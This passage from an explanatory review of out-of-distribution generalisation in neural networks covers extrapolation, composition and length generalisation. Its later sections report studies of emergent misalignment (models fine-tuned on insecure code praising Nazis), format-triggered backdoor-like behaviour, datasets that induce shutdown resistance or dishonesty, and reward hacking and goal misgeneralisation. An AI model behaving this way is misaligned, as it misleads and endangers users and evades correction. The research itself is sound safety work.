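If the true relation is linear, the tendency to extrapolate in straight lines helps, but the examples still have to cover enough directions. The functions y = x and y = |x| are identical for positive x, and a ReLU network can represent either, so positive examples alone can't establish which is correct for negative inputs. For a linear target with d inputs, Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples are enough in the NTK regime for the network to match the target exactly at every distance, provided the examples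 include d perpendicular directions and their opposites. A more practical condition is that the support of the training distribution contains points in every direction from the origin, in which case the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows. When the researchers restricted some inputs to one sign or fixed one of them at a constant value, errors outside the data were much larger.

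So a trained network can make correct predictions outside the range of its data, but this type of network cannot do so for most curved relations.

### How the architecture changes the answer

Replacing ReLU with a different unit changes which functions a network can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the shape of their units resembled the target function. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers. Networks with tanh units, which are S-shaped, could extrapolate an S-curve if the training range was wide enough, but failed on other functions.

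Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their layers together, which lets the prediction follow a curve outside the data. They give a theorem that a network of degree two can learn quadratic functions exactly from examples at ±1 on each axis. The theorem is too broad as stated, because a term such as x₁x₂ is zero at all of those points, so the examples don't determine its coefficient. This problem doesn't arise for y = x² with one input.

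Designers can also build the difficult step into the network, if they know which step that is. For example, a standard method for finding shortest routes on a road map repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. A network that takes the minimum by design only has to learn the addition, which is linear. If it sums its neighbours' values instead, it has to learn the minimum from examples, and may get it right only within their range. Xu and colleagues found that graph networks with suitable built-in steps and training data handled larger maps and unfamiliar road lengths.

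*Layer normalisation* rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread. The transformers behind language models use it or a close relative. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that one such layer in an infinitely wide network keeps the average output, over random starts, within a finite limit for any training set, however large the input. Without the layer, the average output grows without bound for some training sets. The layer limits the output because doubling an already huge input doubles nearly every value in the layer, and the rescaling cancels the change. In their experiments with straight, curved and wavy targets, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

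A bounded prediction may be safer in a robot arm, one of Ziomek and colleagues' examples, but it is not necessarily more accurate. For y = x², a network that levels off near the edge of its training data predicts about 1 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. A straight line predicts 5, which is closer. The guarantee that predictions stay bounded also depends on the training procedure. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, no limit holds for all the parameter settings that minimise the loss, so the stability comes from the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

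### Drift towards the best constant guess

Photographs and text produced a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards a single answer. It is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best guess for someone who knows the training answers but can't see the input:

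f* = the value f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

As with the flood insurance, this is the mean for squared error and the share of each class in the training labels for cross-entropy.

The researchers tested eight datasets with three losses. The shifts included distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, drawings of office furniture for networks trained on product photos, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and Amazon reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant. The review test, the only one with text, is the weakest evidence. To increase the shift, the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, which probably favours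 reviews on which the model was unsure anyway.

Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a limited set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the constants that the network adds at each layer. In networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, the output calculated from these constants alone closely matched the optimal constant solution. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for transformers that predict missing entries in tables. Under an assumption about how attention behaves far from the data, all very distant queries receive the same prediction.

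Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits that they had deliberately altered to make the network misclassify them produced stronger signals than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs gave predictions closer to the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but further from it when they added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

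Where the drift occurs, designers can use it to make a network decline unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a program earns 1 point for classifying a picture correctly, loses 4 for a mistake and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As pictures become less like the training data, a network that predicts these rewards drifts towards predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it declines more often. An ordinary classifier, which has no such default, almost never declined.

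### How growth and drift fit together

The two findings concern inputs that are far from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow ever larger along a fixed direction. The inputs in Kang and colleagues' work mostly differ in pattern rather than size, since a sketch of a dog has pixel values in much the same range as a photograph of one. Kang and colleagues' proof also assumes inputs of limited size.

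A linear model with 3,072 inputs shows both effects. Suppose the training inputs vary only along one direction, where the right answer is 5 + 2s for position s, and the average of s is zero. Gradient descent starting from zero weights learns this rule and leaves the weights for every other direction at zero. A new input of length 1 in a random direction typically has s of about ±0.018, so the prediction stays within about 0.04 of 5, the best constant guess. Multiplying the same input by 1,000 typically moves the prediction about 36 away from 5. The number of dimensions matters because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is usually nearly perpendicular to the few directions that the model uses.

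A classifier's confidence also depends on whether an input is unusually large or only unfamiliar. If the score of one class grows as 2x while the score of the only other class stays at 0, the model gives the first class a probability of 88% at x = 1 and about two billionths less than 100% at x = 10. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data in this way. An unfamiliar pattern of ordinary size would usually make the same classifier less confident.

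Rocha and colleagues list normalisation, and the requirement that outputs be probabilities, among the reasons why some networks' outputs settle instead of growing. Both do prevent runaway outputs, but Kang and colleagues found similar drift in networks with no normalisation, so normalisation isn't a necessary cause. The level at which a normalised network settles also doesn't have to be the best constant guess.

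Some networks do neither, because an unfamiliar input can consist of familiar parts. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) examined a network trained on small face photographs to restore damaged images. On images from outside the training set, the network's output closely matched a formula that recombines local patches of the training images, at least when the input was very noisy.

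### What exact extrapolation requires

Rocha and colleagues propose, as a general rule for all these cases, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. An approximation fitted to one region is not guaranteed to be accurate elsewhere, however small its error in that region.

To extrapolate correctly, a network needs an architecture that can represent the true relation exactly and data that shows which of the representable relations is the true one. A ReLU network can represent y = |x|, and it extrapolates that function almost without error if the training range includes the corner. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data that covers only three of them doesn't determine the other 47.

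Their measurements with *GELU*, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, contradict the intuition that a GELU network would grow on one side of the data and level off on the other. That intuition comes from the shape of the function. A GELU unit outputs zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is almost exactly z when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is large and negative.

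The researchers trained a network with 64 GELU units on y = x² between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights grew to the right, and the 30 with negative weights grew to the left. Together they gave the network a slope of 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left, so it grew on both sides. It predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, but the true value at both points is 40,000. Across five widths and three random starts, 14 of 15 networks grew on both sides. The other network ended with only positive input weights and levelled off on the left. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded in both directions, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

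These networks had one input, one hidden layer and no normalisation, so the numbers don't apply to language models, even those that use GELU. But the results show that a network's behaviour can't be reliably predicted from that of a single unit.

The proposed rule is hard to fault as a condition for being right at any distance from the data, but it is too strict as an account of useful prediction. The straight-line continuation of y = x² was off by only 0.01 at x = 1.1, and the GELU network followed the parabola more closely between −6 and 6 than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did. An approximation may be good enough for someone who needs a forecast slightly beyond the data. Rocha and colleagues mention that a network that levels off can stay close to a target that also levels off, without having learned why the target does so.

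One experiment used a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre to test whether a model can identify when its answers are reliable. A model that had recovered the exact rule could identify 56.3% of questions about points far from the training data as ones that the data settles. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those same questions, and measures based on distance from the data rated the questions as the most uncertain of all. Whether the data settles a question therefore depends on which rules the model can consider as well as on distance.

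A model can only benefit from this if the right rule is among those it can represent. Rocha and colleagues argue that in every known remedy a person built in the necessary structure, as with the minimum in the route-finding network. They think this limits what larger networks can achieve without such help. Their experiments with small fitted curves support the point about representation, but they can't show whether a large network could find the structure by itself.

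## New combinations of familiar parts, and longer inputs

A network may also be right about a case far from its data if it learned the parts of that case separately. This is called *composition*. Suppose a taxi company has records of thousands of ordinary rides at 2 per kilometre. One passenger took a dog on a 2 km ride and paid 7, and another took skis on a 3 km ride and paid 10. We know the price per kilometre from the ordinary rides, so the dog must have cost 3 and the skis 4. A 2 km ride with both, which nobody has taken, should therefore cost 11.

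If one ride in 10,000 includes a dog and one in 10,000 includes skis, independently of each other, then one in 100 million includes both. A company with 100,000 recorded rides would have about ten of each and almost certainly none with both. With 1,000 such extras there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three, but a model needs only 1,000 surcharges to price them all. Composition is the best-supported way for a network to get cases of near-zero training probability right, because the data only has to cover the parts and the rule for combining them.

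### Combining features that occurred once

Zhou, Ma and Ge turn this calculation into a theorem in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. Each example has a few of d possible features active, and the features occur independently with very different frequencies. The right answer is a weighted sum of the active features, and the recorded answer adds random noise with variance σ². There are far more features than examples. As in the earlier linear cases, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that give the best fit.

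If the frequencies fall steeply enough, most examples contain at most one rare feature. The many examples without rare features determine the weights of the common ones, and one more example is then enough to determine the weight of a rare one, as with the dog. Without noise, the model recovers the exact weights of nearly all the rare features in its data, and its error on new combinations of them shrinks towards zero as the data grows. With noise, a rare feature that occurred m times adds an error of the order of σ² ln(d)/m to every case that contains it. A combination of t singletons, features that occurred only once, adds about σ²t, apart from the logarithm. If the driver had written 8 instead of 7 for the ride with the dog, the model's prediction for every later ride with a dog would be 1 too high.

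Feldman's theorem is about how singletons help with further examples of the same kind. Here a memorised singleton also helps in combinations with other singletons.

The theorem covers only linear models, which add up their parts by construction, so it doesn't show that a neural network would learn to do so. It also requires feature frequencies to fall faster than Zipf's law, in proportion to 1/k^α, where α must be above 1 if there is no noise and above 2 if there is. When frequencies fall more slowly, more examples contain two rare features, and training can't separate their effects. If the dog and the skis had always travelled together, for a joint surcharge of 7, the smallest weights would assign 3.5 to each, and the prediction for a ride with only the dog would be 0.5 too high. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors rose when α was 1, as in Zipf's law.

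### Networks that add three pictures

Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on a task where each input is three pictures of handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The training set had about 40,000 such triples. They added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave them the values 0 to 9. Each character appeared in exactly one training triple, and no two appeared in the same triple. The test inputs combined two of these characters with a new picture of an ordinary digit.

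Three of the networks processed each picture separately with a ResNet-18 and then combined the results by addition or with one or two trained layers. A fourth treated the three pictures as the colour channels of a single image, so it mixed them from the first layer. The researchers trained each network with and without strong *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps parameters small and here prevented the networks from fully memorising the training data. The table gives the average squared error on the test inputs.

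| How the network combines the pictures | Memorises | Does not memorise |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then one trained layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then two trained layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes them from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

A squared error of 0.18 means the predicted sum is typically off by about 0.4. A network that read the digit correctly and always guessed 9 for the two characters together would have a squared error of about 14.7. The mixing network did worse than that, even though it had fitted its training data almost perfectly. It had memorised the characters only as parts of whole triples, so memorising them was useless for new combinations.

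The test used the same ten character images as the training set, so it shows recombination of familiar images, not recognition of new drawings. Weight decay also affects everything else a network learns, so differences between the two columns are harder to interpret than differences between the rows. The designers had also decided in advance that the three pictures were separate parts, whereas a network trained on ordinary text or photographs has to learn what the parts are.

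### Parts that never varied in training

Neural networks have long struggled to combine familiar parts in new ways. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. They trained recurrent networks, the standard language networks before transformers, on many combinations of other verbs but on "jump" only by itself. The networks then failed on almost every command that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice". SCAN became a standard reference in the debate about composition, but it is weak evidence about today's language models, which have seen most common verbs in very many combinations.

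*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) describes one such failure more exactly. Its simplest example has four inputs, each 1 or −1. If x₁ is 1, the right answer is x₂ × x₃, and otherwise it is x₃ × x₄. During training, x₂ is always 1, so the true rule and a rule that replaces x₂ × x₃ with x₃ give the same answers on all the training data.

Their hypothesis is that gradient descent tends to learn terms in which fewer inputs are multiplied together, so the network learns x₃ instead of x₂ × x₃. When x₂ starts to vary, this network is wrong on the quarter of inputs where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. More generally, the hypothesis implies that half the average squared error equals the share of inputs on which flipping the frozen input would change the right answer. Both are one half here, since a quarter of the answers are off by 2 and the average squared error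 is therefore 1. Abbe and colleagues prove the hypothesis for linear regression, and their experiments with transformers and other networks closely matched it.

The network learned to multiply x₃ by x₄, and it could have multiplied x₂ by x₃ in the same way, as the true rule requires. The true rule is in one sense simpler than the learned rule, because it multiplies two neighbouring inputs in both cases, while the learned rule copies in one case and multiplies in the other. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a learner that preferred the shortest description might therefore find the true rule. The failure depends on which kind of simplicity the training method favours.

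### Grokking

Training can also switch a network from one rule to another long after the loss is close to zero. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as addition modulo 97, where results start again from 0 after 96, and withheld some of the entries as a test. In some runs, the network soon fitted all the training entries but did hardly better than chance on the others. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after many times as many steps. Power and colleagues called this *grokking*. A common explanation is that storing entries one by one takes larger parameters than a rule for the whole table, so weight decay keeps pushing the network towards the rule even when the training loss can barely fall any further.

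The withheld entries were chosen at random from the table, so they come from the same distribution as the training entries. Success on them shows that the network can combine familiar numbers in new ways within that distribution. If half of the 9,409 entries are used for training, each number still occurs in about 97 training entries. A network that has never seen 15 + 60 has still seen 15 added to roughly half of all the numbers. A test outside the distribution would withhold entries systematically, for example every sum in which both numbers exceed 50.

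Grokking is therefore better evidence of when to test a network than of how far it can extrapolate. Someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

### Why longer additions fail

Length is the most studied systematic difference between training and test data. Transformers trained to add short numbers often fail on longer ones, for several reasons. This happens even though addition seems ideal for composition, since a person who can add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones by repeating the same steps.

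A transformer needs extra information about each token's position. If every training sum has at most ten digits, no gradient has shaped what the model does with later positions. The model also has to match digits of the same place value, and the distance between them grows with the length of the numbers. In "123+456" they are four characters apart, but in a sum of two ten-digit numbers they are eleven apart. A model that has learned to look back by a few fixed distances fits all its training data but fails on sums one digit longer. Cho and colleagues reduced this problem in 2024 by giving digits of the same place value the same position label, which builds the matching into the network.

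Long carries are also rare in random sums. In 999,999 + 1, a carry starts at the last digit and passes through five more places. With random digits, a place produces its own carry 45% of the time and passes on an incoming carry 10% of the time, when its two digits sum to 9. The probability that a carry starts at a given place and passes through the next five is therefore about 4.5 in a million. Such a carry occurs in only about 2 in 10,000 random fifty-digit sums and can't occur in a five-digit sum, so a model can score well on random sums without having learned long carries.

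### Which tasks transfer to longer inputs

Counting transfers to longer inputs more easily than addition does. To decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, a transformer can average over all the positions, and the average means the same at any length. C-RASP, a programming language designed for analysing transformers, contains only operations of this sort. Its programs can count the positions so far that meet some condition and compare the counts, but they can't look up an item by its content.

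According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalise to longer inputs exactly when a task has a short program in a language related to C-RASP. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for C-RASP itself in 2025. Their proof assumes an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. Gradient descent uses only a sample of the inputs and may find a different solution.

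Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, checked C-RASP and six other theories against experiments. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | C-RASP's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain a 1? | transfers | transferred |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | transfers | transferred |
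| Is the number of ones odd? | fails | failed |
| Add two binary numbers | fails | failed |
| Brackets of one type, unlimited nesting | transfers | transferred |
| Brackets of one type, limited nesting | transfers | failed |
| Find an earlier copy of a token and report what followed it | fails | transferred |

C-RASP's predictions were right on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory's. But always predicting failure would have been right on 10, so C-RASP beat that baseline by only three tasks. The last row of the table shows a limitation of C-RASP, which can't represent the way transformers look items up by content.

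The researchers counted a task as transferred if at least one of 135 trained models (three sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random starts) stayed above their 90% threshold at every length. The results therefore show what training can achieve, and a typical run may do worse. Different tasks also needed different position encodings, which no current theory predicts. Transformers failed at binary addition and at telling whether a count is odd or even, even when Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested them on the same large sizes, so length can't be the only obstacle. On the odd-or-even task, they couldn't even fit the training data.

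Huang's proof guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but does not specify how long. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first estimates of that length. In their analysis, transfer occurs when shorter inputs can reproduce what happens inside the transformer on longer ones. In strings of ones and zeros, for example, 600 ones in 1,000 digits give the same average as six in ten. But 501 ones in 1,000 digits give an average of 0.501, which no string of ten can match, so a model trained only on strings of ten has never had to make such a close decision.

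More examples of the same length may be a poor substitute for longer examples. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, find that using longer training strings can be exponentially more efficient than using more strings, and their experiments support this. Addition is the extreme case, because a training set of five-digit sums never includes a carry through ten places, however large the set is.

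### The dispute over step-by-step reasoning

In all these experiments, the transformer had to answer without first writing out intermediate steps. Most current language models can write out such steps before answering, which is called a *chain of thought*. This should help with composition, because each step can be a familiar operation even if the whole problem is new.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, claim that writing out intermediate steps helps models only near the training distribution. They used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Applying two operations in a row, with repeats allowed, gives four possible sequences. The models learned three of these, with the intermediate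 step written out, and were tested on the fourth. They got 100% right on the sequences they had learned and 0.01% on the new one.

The intermediate step was correct every time, and the mistake came afterwards. In one example, a model that had only practised replacing the letters and then moving the first letter to the end had to do the replacement twice on HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then moved the first letter to the end, as in its training data, and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because shifting a letter 13 places twice gives the original letter.

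Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing language models on the task. On the new sequence, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems alone, both scored zero on one-step problems and almost zero on three-step ones. A model learned the missing sequence quickly after a small amount of training on it, about 1.5 examples in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues consider this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution.

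They also give a theorem that the test error is at most the training error plus 2BΔ and a sampling term. Here B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can't show that a model must fail. When the test contains only sequences that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is higher than any possible loss.

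In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the study, Goedecke raises three objections. He argues that following fixed instructions is computation, whereas reasoning models have to choose between approaches and often reverse a choice. He considers the model he discusses, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters, too small to support any conclusions about large ones. He also points out that people reason badly outside their field, so the study needed a human comparison before calling the models' reasoning a mirage. The runs with billions of parameters largely answer the objection about size. The objection about choosing between approaches stands, and it limits what the experiment can show about mathematics or programming. The comparison with people affects whether the word "mirage" is justified, but not whether the models transfer.

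The narrow training is another problem. Fine-tuning ran for about three million examples, and in the length test all of them had two steps. A model that can solve two-step problems but scores zero on one-step problems has probably learned to always write two steps, which is a different failure from being unable to combine operations.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used more varied training and got very different results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. At each step the model wrote out the current string and the remaining operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems of increasing length.

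| Training problems | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| 3 steps | yes | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| 3 and 5 steps | no | 51 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

The training data contained none of the almost two million possible sequences of nine operations. The distance Δ between training and test problems is therefore 1, as it was for the missing sequence in the letter experiment, yet one model scored 90% and the others close to zero. So Δ doesn't predict whether step-by-step reasoning will transfer.

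Liang and colleagues prove that the error on a whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, provided the steps come from the training distribution. The model trained on single steps shows why that condition matters. It scored 92% on three-step problems but only 22% on nine-step ones, where it would have scored about 77% if its steps had been as reliable as in the shorter problems. This is probably because a nine-step problem starts with a list of nine operations, and the model had never seen a list with more than one, which made the individual steps unfamiliar.

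Leaving the current string and the remaining operations out of the written steps lowered the average score on seven-step problems from 85% to 68%. In another test, one operation occurred only in single-step training problems, while the other four also occurred in longer ones. The models still got between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems right, depending on the operation. This test is similar to the "jump" test in SCAN, and the results were much better, but Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included examples of reversing strings and removing duplicates.

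The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but variety in the training problems is a plausible one. A model trained on only three sequences can learn each as a fixed routine, and the loss does not favour breaking them into parts. Five operations can form 125 three-step sequences, so learning the operations is easier than learning a routine for each sequence.

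## Behaviour that spreads from narrow training data

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, in which the assistant always supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards, when asked about things unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

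*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how far the behaviour spread.

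Two control datasets help identify the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching requests account for the insecure code without implying malicious intent (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

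Other narrow training data can have the same effect as insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects besides code, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

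The test questions lie outside the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining text surely contains many villainous characters. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed which existing behaviour the model produces. Wang and colleagues also caused misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gave the model a score for each answer but no examples of bad advice to copy. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

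### Odd effects of harmless data

Harmless training data can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved more generally as if it lived in the 19th century, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). Another of their datasets mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues found that when one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

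Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for such datasets. Their program generated sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each, and kept those whose effects were hard to predict from the text. It found 6,575 datasets that induced one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers identified an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%, so part of the surprise comes from people missing cues in the data.

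These numbers don't measure how often ordinary data has side effects, because the program searched for datasets that do. The threshold was also low, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour was clearly more frequent after training than before and occurred in at least three test answers.

The problem has occurred in real products, though. Ye and colleagues report that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills made it more dishonest, and that Anthropic discovered this after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

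In a less serious case, OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that happened to favour answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses, so the habit stayed mostly within the personality OpenAI had rewarded. But GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than the model before it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes finding many examples with goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The habit therefore spread at least partly through later training data, which makes this case weaker evidence of generalisation from the original reward.

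### The coin at the end of the level

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups emergent misalignment with an older problem, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards could not determine which goal the agent learned. When the researchers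 moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

An agent can also pick up a coin by accident on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

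A small change to the training levels was enough for agents to learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it, even far outside the training range. Once the coin's position varied during training, going to the end of the level no longer always earned the reward.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

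### Why a broad trait may be easier to learn

The insecure-code data fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for Python", and a broader one, "be harmful". One explanation for emergent misalignment is that learning the broader rule is an easier way to lower the loss.

Suppose two parameters, a and b, affect how harmful a model's answers are. Raising a by 1 makes every answer 3 units more harmful, because pretraining has already built up a general pattern of harmful speech. Raising b by 1 makes only answers to coding requests more harmful, by 1 unit. Fitting the insecure code requires making answers to coding requests 10 units more harmful, so 3a + b = 10. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves a three times as fast as b and stops at a = 3 and b = 1. Answers to unrelated questions then become 3a = 9 units more harmful, although the training loss doesn't include them. The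 narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 10, fits equally well, but the sum of its squared parameters is 100 instead of 10.

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that general misalignment is easier to reach than narrow misalignment, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe that result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and also found that, in most of their comparisons, models with a lower training loss were more misaligned. When they varied the learning-rate schedule for one model trained on risky financial advice, they found no run that fitted the advice as well while staying clearly better aligned elsewhere. Both findings fit the explanation, although changing the schedule is only a mild way to look for a different solution.

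Wang and colleagues looked for something like parameter a inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal values into features, in this case 2.1 million. One feature that became more active after training on bad advice responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's internal values produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests predicting such effects by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features weaken during such training and that restoring them also improves the answers, so the first feature alone doesn't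 fully explain the misalignment.

### Misalignment that depends on the context

If the training data in the two-parameter example also includes ordinary conversations, whose answers should not shift, then 3a must equal 0 and the exact fit becomes a = 0 and b = 10. Unrelated questions get normal answers again, but anything that resembles a coding request still gets the full shift.

Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested each model on general questions, first without and then with a cue that resembled the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

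| Training data | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | a similar teaching request | near 0% | 7.1% |

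When ordinary chat made up only 10% of the training data, almost all of the misalignment on plain questions disappeared. The broad trait seems to be the easier solution only while nothing in the data contradicts it. The last row also qualifies the original control, because the teaching requests had confined the misalignment in GPT-4.1 to similar requests. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate with the cue was only 0.3% after the same training.

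Even without added chat, the effect weakens with distance from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded how models represented 822 user questions before fine-tuning and measured how far each was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant questions tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the researchers averaged groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest.

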